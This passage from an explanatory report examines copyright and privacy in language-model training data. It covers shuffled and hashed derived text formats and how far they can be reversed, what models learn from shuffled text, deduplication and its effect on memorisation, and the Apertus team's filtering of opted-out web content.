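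The argument is fairly strong for word counts and text shuffled by word, but much weaker for text shuffled by sentence. Iacino and colleagues advise against publishing n-grams longer than ten words, and many sentences in novels are longer than that. NFDI's *Derived Text Formats*, from Germany's national programme for research data, describes a large corpus of shuffled sentences as copyright-free if the individual sentences are not protected. Shuffled sentences may not meet that condition, and OSCAR's shuffled paragraphs are even less likely to.

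It is also unsettled how difficult reconstruction must be for a text to no longer count as a copy. Iacino and colleagues would like courts to consider whether someone could reconstruct the text with reasonable effort, the test used for anonymous data in data protection law. They concede that copyright law currently contains no such standard, so a text that somebody could restore only with enormous effort may still be a copy. Yet in their conclusions they require only that nobody can restore it "with trivial effort". Better software could also make a text restorable after other people have downloaded the file.

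Authors might also object to the distortion of their work, which German law lets them prohibit if it harms their legitimate interests. Putting a novel's paragraphs in random order certainly distorts it. Iacino and colleagues answer that nobody is meant to read such a file, but they still see a non-negligible risk. News and science publishers, some of which sell text to AI developers, may argue that free derived formats damage this business.

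They also count a trained language model as a derived text format, because it represents information from its training texts as numbers. A year later, the Munich court applied a test similar to their reconstruction test when it found song lyrics in the weights of OpenAI's models.

In May 2026 the German standards body DIN published a draft standard for these formats, *Sprachressourcen und Sprachtechnologie*. It includes requirements for combining several formats of one text. Without such requirements, someone could rebuild a novel from one file containing every odd-numbered word and another containing every even-numbered word.

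### Restoring the order of shuffled words

The ten words in the sentence "yesterday the beekeeper sold her last honey to a baker" are all different, so they have 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 possible orders. Identifying the original order takes log₂(3,628,800), or about 22 bits of information. That is equivalent to the answers to about 22 yes-or-no questions that each halve the number of candidates.

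A language model can supply most of these answers itself. It gives a tiny probability to nearly all of the orders, such as "honey a the last to", because they aren't English. If 16 plausible orders remain, only four bits are missing. But "yesterday a baker sold her last honey to the beekeeper" uses the same ten words and is just as good English, so the words alone don't show who sold the honey.

Longer sentences are far harder to put back in order. Twenty different words have about 2.4 quintillion possible orders, so singling out one order takes about 61 bits of information. For forty-seven different words, it takes about 197 bits. The number of plausible orders also rises, because a long sentence usually contains several nouns or clauses that could be swapped.

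Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Language Re-generation*, measured how often a model finds the right order. They took small models that other researchers had trained on altered English, using the GPT-2 design OpenAI published in 2019. They fine-tuned each model on 100,000 pairs of altered and original sentences, then tested it on 1,000 new sentences.

| Shuffling | Short sentences, restored exactly | Long sentences, restored exactly |
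|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 23% | 1% |
| Within groups of three tokens | 17% | 25% |

The short sentences came from spoken English and averaged about 12 words, while the long ones came from books and averaged about 47. Given long, fully shuffled sentences, the model often wrote text that was structured like ordinary English but had little to do with the original. Shuffling within groups of three offers poor protection, because each group has only six possible orders. Even when the model missed the exact wording of a long sentence, it usually recovered most of the grammatical relations between the words.

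In *Reconstructing Shuffled Text* (2025), the literary scholar Keli Du, with Ackerschewski and other colleagues, tried the same thing with copyright in mind. They fine-tuned a large language model to restore source texts from derived formats. They describe the results as mixed but not very successful overall, and hope this will encourage scholars to publish more data in these formats.

Both experiments suggest that long stretches of fully shuffled text are hard to restore, but a stronger attack might succeed. Mohammadi and colleagues chose models that had not been trained on ordinary English because they were studying how models learn grammar. A current model has been trained on far more text, possibly including the original version of a shuffled novel. It might then identify the book from the characters' names and reproduce its word order from memory.

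The share of perfectly restored sentences is also a strict measure of success. A court could find eleven correct words in a row enough, and restoring 1 per cent of the sentences in a 5,000-sentence novel would still yield 50 sentences. The segments from *Effi Briest* should be easier to restore than the long sentences in the experiment because they have only 20 tokens each. Their part-of-speech labels would also help an attacker.

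Shuffling does even less to protect personal data. If a program shuffles the beekeeper's profile by line, the line with her name and telephone number stays intact. If it shuffles the words within segments of 20, the name and number are probably still in the same segment, and they can be connected without grammar.

### Hiding the words and keeping their order

Other formats do the reverse of shuffling. They keep the sequence of the text and replace each word with something that people can't read.

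One candidate was the embedding, a list of numbers with which a language model represents a token in its context. Embeddings support many kinds of literary analysis, and nobody can read them directly. *INVBERT* (Kugler, Münker and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a computer could recover the text from them. It assumed that an attacker can run known texts through BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and collect the resulting embeddings. With enough pairs of text and embeddings, the attacker can train a second model to turn embeddings back into text.

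They trained such models on fan fiction and old books from Project Gutenberg, using one graphics processor. When the attacker also had BERT's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, the attack restored around 97 per cent of the text without errors. A tenth of the training data was enough for this, and with a hundredth the attack still restored about 65 per cent of sentences. Without the tokenizer, it restored between 75 and 92 per cent of sentences perfectly when it used all the training data. The stronger attack also restored all fifteen quotations they tried from the *Harry Potter* books.

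Embeddings are much easier to reverse than shuffled text because each one stands for a single token and they stay in the original order, so an attacker doesn't have to search through possible orders. Kugler and colleagues advise libraries and publishers against releasing embeddings. That advice seems right, at least where others can run the model that produced them.

*Overcoming Copyright Barriers in Corpus Distribution Through Non-Reversible Hashing* (Amalvy, Labatut and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format for sharing annotations with people who already own the text. Suppose a researcher has marked every character's name in a recent novel and wants to share the marks. She runs each word through a hash function, which turns it into a fixed code, and publishes the codes with her marks. Another researcher who owns the novel hashes the words in his copy, lines up the two sequences of codes and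 transfers the marks to his text.

The copies needn't be identical. Amalvy and colleagues tested the method on three editions each of *Frankenstein*, *Moby Dick* and *Pride and Prejudice*. When the two editions were close enough, the method correctly matched between 98.7 and 99.79 per cent of tokens, depending on the novel.

An attacker could hash every word in a dictionary and look up the codes. To prevent this, the method shortens each code so that many words share it. With 256 possible codes and a dictionary of 50,000 words, each code would match almost 200 words on average. Amalvy and colleagues conclude that the attacker cannot know which of these words is correct.

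That holds only for a word seen outside its sentence. If a language model has a perplexity of 30 on the novel, it needs about five bits of information to identify each token, and a code with 256 values can provide up to eight. In principle the codes and the model together would then determine most of the text, though finding it might take a long search. The matching software already does this on a small scale. Where a word is missing from the user's copy, it can use a language model to predict the most likely word and check whether the code fits. Amalvy and colleagues write that using this to reconstruct the whole text would violate copyright law, which is true but doesn't make it impossible. Shorter codes would make the attack harder and the matching less reliable.

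Hashing also does little for a developer who wants to train a chatbot. Without the novel, the developer has only a sequence of codes, which they wouldn't need for training if they had the text.

### What models learn from shuffled words

Shuffled text is useful for tasks in which the choice of words matters most. In *Shifting Sentiments*, Du fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Du trained some models on the original reviews and others on the same reviews with the words in random order, then tested all of them on reviews in normal order.

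| Training reviews | Accuracy after original text | Accuracy after shuffled text |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 2,000 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| 4,000 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The loss was modest but grew with the amount of training data. Du also replaced random words with labels such as NOUN or VERB. Accuracy barely fell until about half the words were replaced, and Du suggests replacing 40 per cent as a good compromise between usefulness and copyright. DistilBERT had already learned English from ordinary text, so the experiment shows only that such a model can learn a simple task from shuffled examples, not that it could learn the language from them.

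Sinha and colleagues tested the larger claim in 2021. They trained several RoBERTa models, an improved version of BERT, from scratch on Wikipedia and a large collection of books. For one model, they shuffled all the words within each sentence. For others, they kept sequences of two, three or four words together and shuffled the sequences. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary text for standard tests of language understanding.

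The models did almost as well as one trained on normal sentences. With all words shuffled in pretraining, accuracy fell from about 86 per cent to about 83 on MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. On PAWS, which uses pairs of sentences that share most of their words but may differ in meaning, it fell from about 94 to about 90. The models seemed to learn mainly which words occur together, and word order in pretraining seemed to matter little.

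Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, found a simpler explanation for part of this result. The shuffling had not removed all the order, because Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words and only then split them into tokens. If the software splits "beekeeper" into "bee" and "keeper", these two tokens stay next to each other in the right order even after shuffling. A model can learn from many such cases that position matters and how neighbouring tokens relate. Sentence length gave the models further, weaker clues.

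Abdou and colleagues also showed that the shuffled models had looked better than they were because of the choice of test. Other tests of language understanding require more knowledge of word order than a model can pick up during fine-tuning. Such tests exist because a model that knows only which words go together can tell that the honey sentence is about selling honey, but not who sold it.

*Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation* (2026) criticises experiments that shuffle tokens instead of words. The Czech word "maluje", for instance, may be split into the tokens "ma" and "luje", and scattering these across a sentence damages the word as well as the word order. Developers who shuffle training data also have to choose between words and tokens. Shuffling tokens removes more of the original order than shuffling whole words does, and it also breaks up the vocabulary.

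BERT and RoBERTa learn by filling in gaps in a text, using the words on both sides. Chatbots learn by predicting the next token, so results from BERT and RoBERTa don't directly apply to them. Kallini and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 models, which also predict the next token, on English altered in various ways. The more an alteration disturbed the normal arrangement of words, the worse the models generally learned the altered English, and sentences with their words in random order were the hardest to learn.

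Part of this difficulty is unavoidable. If the ten words of a sentence appear in random order, even a perfect model can't reliably predict which comes next. The randomness adds up to 22 bits per sentence, or 2.2 per word, which alone can multiply the perplexity by about 4.5. Kallini and colleagues therefore also used fixed rearrangements, in which every sentence of a given length follows the same pattern. These add no randomness, but they were still harder for the models to learn than normal English.

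Researchers disagree about how general language models' preference for natural language is. In 2025, Someya and colleagues attributed the preference to related words usually being close together, while Ziv and colleagues argued that the models learn impossible languages about as readily as natural ones. The dispute is mostly about whether the models resemble human learners. It matters less to developers, because a model that has learned shuffled sentences perfectly will produce shuffled sentences.

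Such a model could still learn to write normally from a smaller amount of unshuffled text, but the results of Mohammadi and colleagues are discouraging. After fine-tuning on 100,000 pairs, their model for fully shuffled text produced sentences with a perplexity of about 1,400, as measured by an ordinary GPT-2 model, compared with about 130 for the original sentences. This evidence is indirect because the task was to restore sentences, not to write freely. A larger model with more normal text would surely do better, but it would then be learning its grammar from that text.

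All these models are tiny by the standards of late 2026. Bigger ones might learn more from shuffled words, but they can't recover facts that the shuffling has erased, such as who sold honey to whom, unless some other text states them.

### What shuffling sentences removes

Shuffling a corpus by sentence keeps the word order within each sentence, so a model can still learn to write grammatical sentences. But it removes the connections between sentences. Suppose a story reads: "The beekeeper found the hives empty. She blamed her neighbour's pesticide. A week later she learned that it was mites." Once these sentences are scattered through a large corpus, a reader can't tell who "she" is in the second, or that the third corrects her mistake.

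Shuffling sentences across documents is likely to train a model to ignore earlier sentences, which is worse than leaving a gap in its knowledge. A model learns to use earlier text because it helps predict the next token, and the preceding sentence doesn't help if it always comes from an unrelated document. Shuffling within each document would do less harm, because the earlier sentences would still reveal the topic, the characters' names and the author's style. The model would still lose the order of events and the steps of an argument.

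Sentence-shuffled text was good enough for an earlier generation of models. ELMo, a 2018 model that provided embeddings to other programs, learned from the One Billion Word Benchmark, a collection of news sentences in random order. It did well on tasks that deal with one sentence at a time, such as finding names. When Google published BERT later that year, its developers wrote that training on whole documents instead of this benchmark was critical for getting long continuous passages, but they did not report a comparison.

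The OSCAR team's return to whole documents also suggests that sentence order matters, but it doesn't test this either. Abadji and colleagues expected the new version to suit generative models better, but they changed the filtering and language identification at the same time. Even comparing models trained on the old and new versions would therefore not isolate the effect of order.

None of the training experiments described above changes only the order of sentences. The claim that sentence shuffling weakens a model's ability to follow narrative and argument therefore rests on how training works and on what developers chose to do. The claim is very likely true, but the size of the loss and the amount of intact text needed to repair it are unknown.

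A direct test would be to train two models on the same books, one with the sentences in order and one with them shuffled. Average perplexity could hide much of the difference, since many tokens are predictable from their own sentence. Comparing the models on the last page of a story, with and without the earlier pages, or asking them why a character changed her mind would be more informative. These abilities matter far more for a chatbot that has to follow a long conversation or work through a contract than they did for ELMo.

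## Removing duplicate text

Deduplication removes repeated text from a corpus. Unlike shuffling, it keeps the remaining text in its normal order, and it mainly changes how often a model is trained on each passage. Most developers already do it, largely to avoid wasting computing time, but it also reduces memorisation.

The web contains a lot of duplicate text. News sites carry the same agency reports, and shops use the same template for every product. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one 61-word sentence of wedding advice 61,036 times in C4, a large web corpus whose creators had already tried to remove duplicates.

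### Finding repeated passages

A suffix array finds passages that repeat word for word. Suppose the whole corpus is the word "banana". The software lists every suffix, meaning the text from each position to the end: banana, anana, nana, ana, na, a. It then sorts the list alphabetically, which puts suffixes that begin the same way next to each other: a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. "Ana" and "anana" both begin with "ana", so "ana" occurs twice in the word.

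For a real corpus, the software joins all the documents into one long sequence and stores only each suffix's starting position. It then compares each suffix in the sorted list with the next. When Lee and colleagues found a passage of at least 50 tokens in two documents, they removed it from one of them.

The largest corpora are too big for a single suffix array, so developers split them into parts called shards and search each one separately. This misses copies that land in different shards. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many copies survive, assuming that the software deletes every copy that shares a shard with another. If a passage has C copies spread at random over N shards, the expected share that survives is (1 − 1/N)^(C−1). With ten copies and 56 shards, about 8.5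 copies survive on average.

### Finding near-duplicate documents

Exact matching can fail when two documents differ by a word here and there. C4 contains advertisements for flights that are identical except for the cities, dates and numbers. To catch these, developers compare the sets of n-grams in two documents, A and B, using the Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

This is the number of n-grams that occur in both documents, divided by the number that occur in at least one.

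The sentence "yesterday the beekeeper sold her last honey to a baker" and a version that ends in "grocer" each have nine pairs of neighbouring words. They share eight, and each has one of its own ("a baker" and "a grocer"), which makes ten different pairs in total. The similarity is 8/10, or 0.8.

Developers often use 5-grams instead, which makes the measure more sensitive to changes. The same two sentences then have a similarity of 5/7, or 0.71. If the second version changes "last" to "first", the similarity is only 1/11, or 0.09, because five of the six 5-grams in each sentence contain the changed word. One change lowers the similarity far less in a long document. If two websites carry the same thousand-word profile of the beekeeper with one word changed, the similarity is about 0.99.

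Comparing every pair among billions of documents would take far too long. MinHash, a method from 1997, avoids this with a hash function that turns each n-gram into an effectively random number. The software keeps only the smallest number for each document. In the example, each of the ten word pairs is equally likely to get the smallest number. If one of the eight shared pairs gets it, both sentences have the same minimum, and otherwise they don't, so the chance of a match is 0.8, the same as the Jaccard similarity.

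One match is weak evidence that two documents are duplicates, so developers use many hash functions. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues used 112 for FineWeb, a public web corpus, and divided the minimums into 14 groups of eight (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024). They treated two documents as duplicates if all eight minimums agreed in at least one group. The probability that two documents with similarity s meet this test is 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, which is 92 per cent when s is 0.8 and 5 per cent when s is 0.5. They then joined matching documents into clusters and kept one random document from each.

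Developers now combine these methods. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model, describes removing identical documents first, then near-duplicates with MinHash, and finally repeated boilerplate with suffix arrays. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using MinHash only to find candidate pairs. A slower check then counts how many tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one document into the other.

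### How the number of copies affects memorisation

Lee and colleagues trained three language models, each with 1.5 billion parameters. One was trained on the original C4 dataset, one on C4 without near-duplicate documents, and one on C4 without repeated passages. Each model generated 100,000 texts without a prompt. The researchers counted a token as memorised if it belonged to a run of 50 tokens that also occurred in the training data.

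| Training corpus | Memorised tokens after one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Without near-duplicate documents | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Without repeated passages | 0.138% | 0.168% |

After one pass, deduplication had reduced memorised output to about a tenth or less, but not to zero. When prompted with the beginnings of training texts, models trained on deduplicated text still copied texts that originally had duplicates more often than those that didn't. This is likely because any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text will miss some copies, according to *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022).

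Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, counted how often each 100-character sequence occurred in the training data of several models and how often the models generated it. The models generated sequences with ten copies about 1,000 times as often as sequences with one. If they had matched the frequencies in the training data, the ratio would have been ten. Removing even some of the copies should therefore reduce memorised output much more than proportionally.

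They also had two of Lee's models generate a million texts each. The model trained on the original C4 reproduced 1,427,212 different 400-character sequences from its training data, while the one trained without repeated passages reproduced 68,090, about a twentieth as many.

Membership inference did little better than guessing on generated sequences that occurred only once in the training data. Deduplication made leaks much rarer, but when the deduplicated model did reproduce training text, an attacker could still recognise most of it. The best of the three tests scored 0.87, compared with 0.88 before deduplication, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

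### Altered copies that survive

A suffix array search can miss a copy that has only a few changes. If someone changes two tokens in a 100-token passage, one a third of the way through and one two thirds, the copy no longer shares any run of 50 tokens with the original. MinHash may miss the passage too, because it compares whole documents, and two long articles that quote the same song can have little else in common.

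Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, tested whether such near-duplicates add to memorisation. They generated canaries of 100 tokens and randomly chose which ones to include in the training data. They added each chosen canary along with several altered versions of it. They then trained four small existing models further on these data, ran membership inference on the original canaries, and calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect.

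| Change to the canary | Effect of one altered copy (exact copy = 1) |
|---|---|
| 10 tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
| One random token inserted between 20-token pieces | 0.83 |
| 10-token pieces reordered until half of all token pairs are reversed | 0.44 |
| Paraphrased by a language model | 0.13–0.34 |

The first two rows give ranges across the models, and the other rows are for GPT-Neo only. Two copies with a tenth of their tokens replaced add more to memorisation than one exact copy. The result for reordered pieces suggests that a shuffled copy of a novel could increase a model's memorisation of that novel if the corpus also contains an intact copy.

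Shared wording mattered much more for memorisation than shared meaning. Replacing ten tokens with plausible alternatives gave 0.65, and replacing them with random ones still gave 0.54. Paraphrases added most to memorisation when they kept most of the original wording.

This may not hold for larger models. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, compared how individual texts would change a model's weights during training. The more capable the model, the more similar the changes from a text and its translation. This suggests that as models become more capable, matching words will find a smaller share of the texts that act as duplicates, though it doesn't show that a model trained on the French translation of an English novel can reproduce the English text.

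Shilov and colleagues also looked for near-duplicates in SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token corpus whose creators had already removed near-duplicate documents. They chose 100 sequences that each occurred about 1,000 times. On average, each sequence also had about 4,000 altered versions within 14 edits of the original. The researchers estimated that removing repeated 50-token passages would still leave about 2,500 versions within 20 edits. Each of these has more than 0.3 times the effect of an exact copy, so together they could have the effect of more than 750 exact copies.

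These sequences are not typical, because the researchers chose them for being repeated so often. Much of the text repeated that often is boilerplate, such as their example of Wikipedia articles about French communes that all follow the same template. But the lyrics of a famous song probably have the same problem, since many websites carry them with small differences in punctuation, spelling or line breaks. The Munich court's finding against OpenAI was about such lyrics.

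### Corpus size and the order of training

Memorisation also depends on how much other text a model sees, and when. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They inserted book passages, biographies, chats and test questions into the training data. They chose at random how often each text appeared, from 0 to 256 times, to separate the effect of repetition from differences in how easy the texts are to learn.

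The same number of copies generally led to less memorisation in the larger corpus, and the larger model needed fewer copies to memorise a text. By the end of training in a separate experiment, 1-billion-parameter models had forgotten texts that appeared only in the first quarter. They memorised more of the texts that appeared only in the last quarter than of those spread over the whole run.

A developer could therefore train on sensitive texts first to reduce memorisation without deleting anything. This has a drawback if those texts are also the best ones, because developers often save high-quality text for the end of training. Wei and colleagues also stress that their tests give only a lower limit on what a model has memorised.

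When a hospital fine-tunes a model on its own notes, the corpus is small, comes last in training, and may go through the model several times. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of passes roughly tripled how often a model regenerated training text, regardless of how many copies of the text the corpus contained. Removing duplicates doesn't prevent the repetition that comes from multiple passes.

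The biographies show another limit of removing duplicates. When each biography appeared 16 times in the training data, someone who already knew most of a person's details could get the rest from the larger model, trained on the smaller corpus, with nearly 100 per cent accuracy. Accuracy was much lower for someone who knew only the name. When Wei and colleagues replaced the exact copies with reworded versions, personal details still leaked. When there were many versions of each biography, the larger model revealed more to someone who knew only the name than it had after training on exact copies.

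This makes deduplication a poor way to protect personal data. If twenty articles give the beekeeper's telephone number in different words, the model is trained on the number twenty times, but the software finds no duplicates. Differential privacy has a related weakness. Kandpal and colleagues note that near-duplicates can have a large combined effect on a model even if the guarantee limits the effect of each one.

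### Effects on what the model can do

Developers usually train on a fixed number of tokens, so each extra copy takes the place of new text. Lee and colleagues found that on ordinary test text, models trained on deduplicated data had perplexity no higher than the model trained on the original data, and sometimes up to 10 per cent lower. They predicted less well only on test texts that had duplicates in the original training data.

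Duplicate text can make a model worse as well as waste computing time. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) devoted a tenth of each training run to repeated documents and varied how often each one appeared. Intermediate numbers of repeats did the most damage. Their largest model, which had 344 million parameters, did worst at around 100 repeats, when it was no better than a model trained without repeats using 67 per cent as much computation. Leaving out the repeated tenth would have saved 10 per cent of the computation and probably given a better model.

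Repeating a set of documents probably harms a model because the set is small enough to memorise but large enough to take up much of the model's capacity, as researchers proposed in 2022. Repeating a whole corpus is less harmful. A 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four passes did almost no harm.

Removing more duplicates can produce worse models. FineWeb comes from 96 snapshots of the web that Common Crawl took over about a decade. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all the snapshots, starting with the newest. This left 4 trillion tokens, and models trained on them were hardly better than models trained without deduplication. Removing duplicates only within each snapshot left 20 trillion tokens and produced better models.

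To find out why, they examined a snapshot from 2013 that had lost about 90 per cent of its text. They trained one model on the remaining text and another on the removed text, which they first deduplicated separately. The removed text produced the better model. The remaining text contained more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted text. Good pages often stay online for years or get copied, so removing their duplicates had increased the share of junk in the old snapshots.

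Penedo and colleagues suspect that most of the benefit comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of documents, and that removing duplicates from clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm. But if those small clusters are left alone, a page that stayed online throughout could appear up to 96 times in the corpus. Models regenerate a text much more often as the number of copies rises, so the version of FineWeb that trains better models probably also carries a higher risk of memorisation.

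Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent compared several rules for how many copies to keep. They trained the same kind of model for 295 billion tokens on each of several versions of an educational part of FineWeb. The average covers eight tests, including Natural Questions and TriviaQA, which test factual knowledge.

| Deduplication | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | Average of eight tests |
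|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.87 | 78.75 | 51.89 |
| Near-duplicate documents only | 27.65 | 77.92 | 51.51 |
| Documents, then one copy of each passage | 24.32 | 77.36 | 52.14 |
| Documents, then more copies of short or rarely repeated passages | 28.14 | 78.89 | 52.90 |

The differences are mostly small, but keeping just one copy of each passage gave the lowest scores on both factual tests, although its average was slightly better than with no deduplication. The most flexible rule gave the highest average of the four. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual successor to FineWeb, reports a similar benefit from putting back some copies of a text, depending on how often it had been duplicated.

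Other evidence is consistent with factual knowledge suffering first. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. Accuracy rose with the number of publications on a topic and with the size of the model. Together, these two factors explained 60 per cent of the variation among 16 models of known size.

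Repetition may help a model both store a fact and recall it. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), large recent models store rare facts nearly as reliably as common ones, but recall the rare ones much less reliably when asked directly. Smaller models also store rare facts much less reliably than common ones.

The facts most at risk from deduplication are those that appear in only one text, which a few other sites have copied. For example, removing the copies of the only article about a small village might leave the model unable to answer questions about the village. Deduplication does not erase rare knowledge in general, though. A fact that appears in a hundred independent articles survives, because the articles are not copies of each other.

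### The copy that remains

Deduplication normally leaves one copy of each protected work in the corpus and doesn't affect works that appeared only once. If the author has opted out, or the work came from a pirate library, the remaining copy is still a problem.

Deduplication is more useful in disputes over the weights and outputs, because it makes extraction less likely. But it helps least with famous works, which are likely to survive in many slightly different versions and whose owners are most likely to sue.

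Even a single copy of personal data can cause harm. The remaining copy of the beekeeper's profile still contains her telephone number. Lee and colleagues warn that deduplication is not enough to protect passwords or medical records, which they say should never be in training data.

Which copy the developer keeps also matters. A developer who chooses at random could keep the copy from a pirate site and delete the one from the publisher. The pipeline in the *Beam Model Technical Report* ranks documents by source and quality before choosing which to keep, and a developer could use such a ranking to prefer licensed copies.

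Removing repeated passages can create a new legal problem. Lee and colleagues point out that author credits often recur across many documents, so the software may delete the credit and leave the text. Wang and colleagues found copyright and licence notices among the most frequently repeated passages in their corpus. Some free licences allow reuse only if the author's name and the licence stay with the work, so a developer relying on one could breach it by deduplicating the text.

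## Leaving out works whose owners object: the Apertus models

Deduplication usually leaves one copy of each work in the corpus, even if its owner has objected to AI training. The developers of Apertus, a family of Swiss language models, wanted to leave such works out altogether. EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the first two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, in September 2025. They also published the code for rebuilding the 15-trillion-token training corpus, so outsiders can check how they filtered it.

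### Applying new opt-outs to old crawls

A website's robots.txt file, one way to opt out under European law, lists the pages each web crawler may not visit. Common Crawl follows the version in place when it visits, but owners can change the file later. If the magazine that profiled the beekeeper started blocking AI crawlers in 2024, a corpus built from older crawls could still contain the profile.

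*Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Apertus team applied recent opt-outs to old pages. The team ranked websites by how much text they contributed to FineWeb and its multilingual successor. It looked up the January 2025 robots.txt files of the top million English sites and the top million in other languages. If a file blocked all crawlers, or at least one of eleven AI crawlers, the team removed everything from that site, going back to 2013. This cut about 8 per cent of the English tokens and 4 per cent of those in other languages.

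The team removed many more documents because it counted a block on any one crawler as an objection. Of the English documents it removed, 82 per cent came from sites that blocked OpenAI's crawler and 64 per cent from sites that blocked Common Crawl's. A developer who respected only blocks on Common Crawl's crawler would have kept more than a third of these documents.

The team treated silence as consent, so it kept text from sites that had gone offline or were too small to make either list. The rule also relies on objections from whoever runs the website, who may not own the text. A novelist whose book is on a pirate site, for example, can't change that site's robots.txt file.

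### Licences and personal identifiers

The team also filtered by licence, but mostly for material other than web pages. It required source code to have a permissive licence, and it applied licence filters to collections of example tasks and to fine-tuning data. It could use an ordinary web page without a licence unless there was a known objection. The beekeeper's profile could therefore enter the training data with all rights reserved, as long as the magazine didn't block crawlers.

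To protect personal data, the team used software to replace email addresses, bank account numbers in the international IBAN format, and IP addresses, which identify devices on the internet, with markers. The team skipped mathematics and code, where ordinary strings of characters too often look like these identifiers. The software did not search for names, street addresses or telephone numbers, so a model could still learn them from the text.

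### Images and sound in Apertus 1.5

In October 2026 the team released Apertus 1.5, which also processes images and sound. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how they trained the earlier small model on about 4 trillion more tokens and the large one on about 2 trillion more. They kept the retroactive opt-outs. When a medical or satellite-image collection combined several sources, they checked the licences of the sources or individual records instead of relying on the collection's overall licence. They left out anything limited to research or non-commercial use, and anything under a share-alike licence, which requires adapted versions to carry the same licence.

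Opt-outs were harder to apply to images. MINT-1T, a huge collection of web pages with their pictures, records the address of each page, so the team could check the sites against its robots.txt records. An allow-list, which keeps only pages from sites in those records, would have discarded about 96 per cent of the collection. The exclusion rule the team had already used for text removes only pages from sites known to object, and it removed about 2 per cent.

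The two results differ so much because the team had compiled its records from FineWeb, and most of MINT-1T comes from sites missing from those records. Under the exclusion rule, the team kept roughly 94 per cent of the collection without knowing what the sites' current robots.txt files contained. The 2 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how many owners object.

Some other image datasets record only where a picture is stored, which may be with a hosting company that doesn't own the picture. The team noted that it couldn't apply website opt-outs to these datasets.

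### The cost of respecting opt-outs

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured the data compliance gap, which they define as the difference in performance between two models that differ only in whether the developer respected opt-outs when choosing the training data. All seven researchers also worked on Apertus.

Researchers trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on two versions of FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb. One was the complete corpus, and the other left out sites that had objected, which removed 8 per cent of the tokens. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, so the comparison shows the effect of losing certain kinds of text, not of training on less text.

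Across ten tests of general knowledge and language understanding, the model trained without opted-out text scored 42.8 on average and the other scored 42.5. The whole advantage comes from Winogrande, a test of working out which noun a pronoun refers to, so it doesn't mean that leaving text out improved the model. The model trained without opted-out text scored 57.5 on Winogrande and the other scored 52.2, where guessing would give 50. Without that test, their averages would be 41.1 and 41.4 respectively. On a test of common sense with five possible answers, both models scored about 20, the same as guessing. If there was a general difference, it was too small for these tests to detect.

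In more specific tests, however, the model that respected opt-outs was noticeably worse on facts from tables, lists and databases, and on false statements that people had written to mislead language models. Fan and colleagues suggest that scientific and medical sites, many of which had opted out, supply much of the structured information, and that newspaper articles help a model resist false claims.

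In another experiment, researchers took a model that had been trained on 1.6 trillion tokens with opt-outs respected and trained it on 100 billion more. They added back text from large sites that had opted out, one subject at a time. PubMedQA is a set of questions based on biomedical research papers.

| Text added back | PubMedQA | Facts about health and science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 44.5 |
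| News | 61.2 | 44.7 |
| Medicine | 63.0 | 46.9 |
| Mathematics and science | 61.6 | 45.6 |

Only the medical text clearly helped, and the gains were small. In a much shorter training run, the same text had not improved the PubMedQA score. The medical text may have helped more partly because there was more of it, since the medical sites supplied about 10 billion tokens and the news sites about 1 billion.

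The lack of any effect from removing news is more surprising. Fan and colleagues also removed 1,158 news publishers from the corpus, whether or not the publishers had opted out, which took out another 4 per cent of the tokens. The average on the ten general tests was 42.6. Scores didn't fall even on questions about political claims or about facts that had changed over time.

### Republished copies

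One likely reason is that other websites had republished the news. A robots.txt file applies only to its own website, so it doesn't cover copies posted elsewhere. Suppose the magazine blocks AI crawlers, but two bloggers have copied the beekeeper's profile onto sites that don't. The filter removes the magazine's page and leaves the blogs' copies. The model can still learn about the beekeeper, so it loses little knowledge, but it also learns the magazine's wording, which the magazine had tried to prevent.

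Fan and colleagues looked for documents that shared a 50-gram with a *New York Times* article. These made up 0.354 per cent of the full corpus and 0.267 per cent of the filtered one, so the filter reduced their share by only about a quarter. One that remained was a personal website's copy of an article about a quantum computing laboratory.

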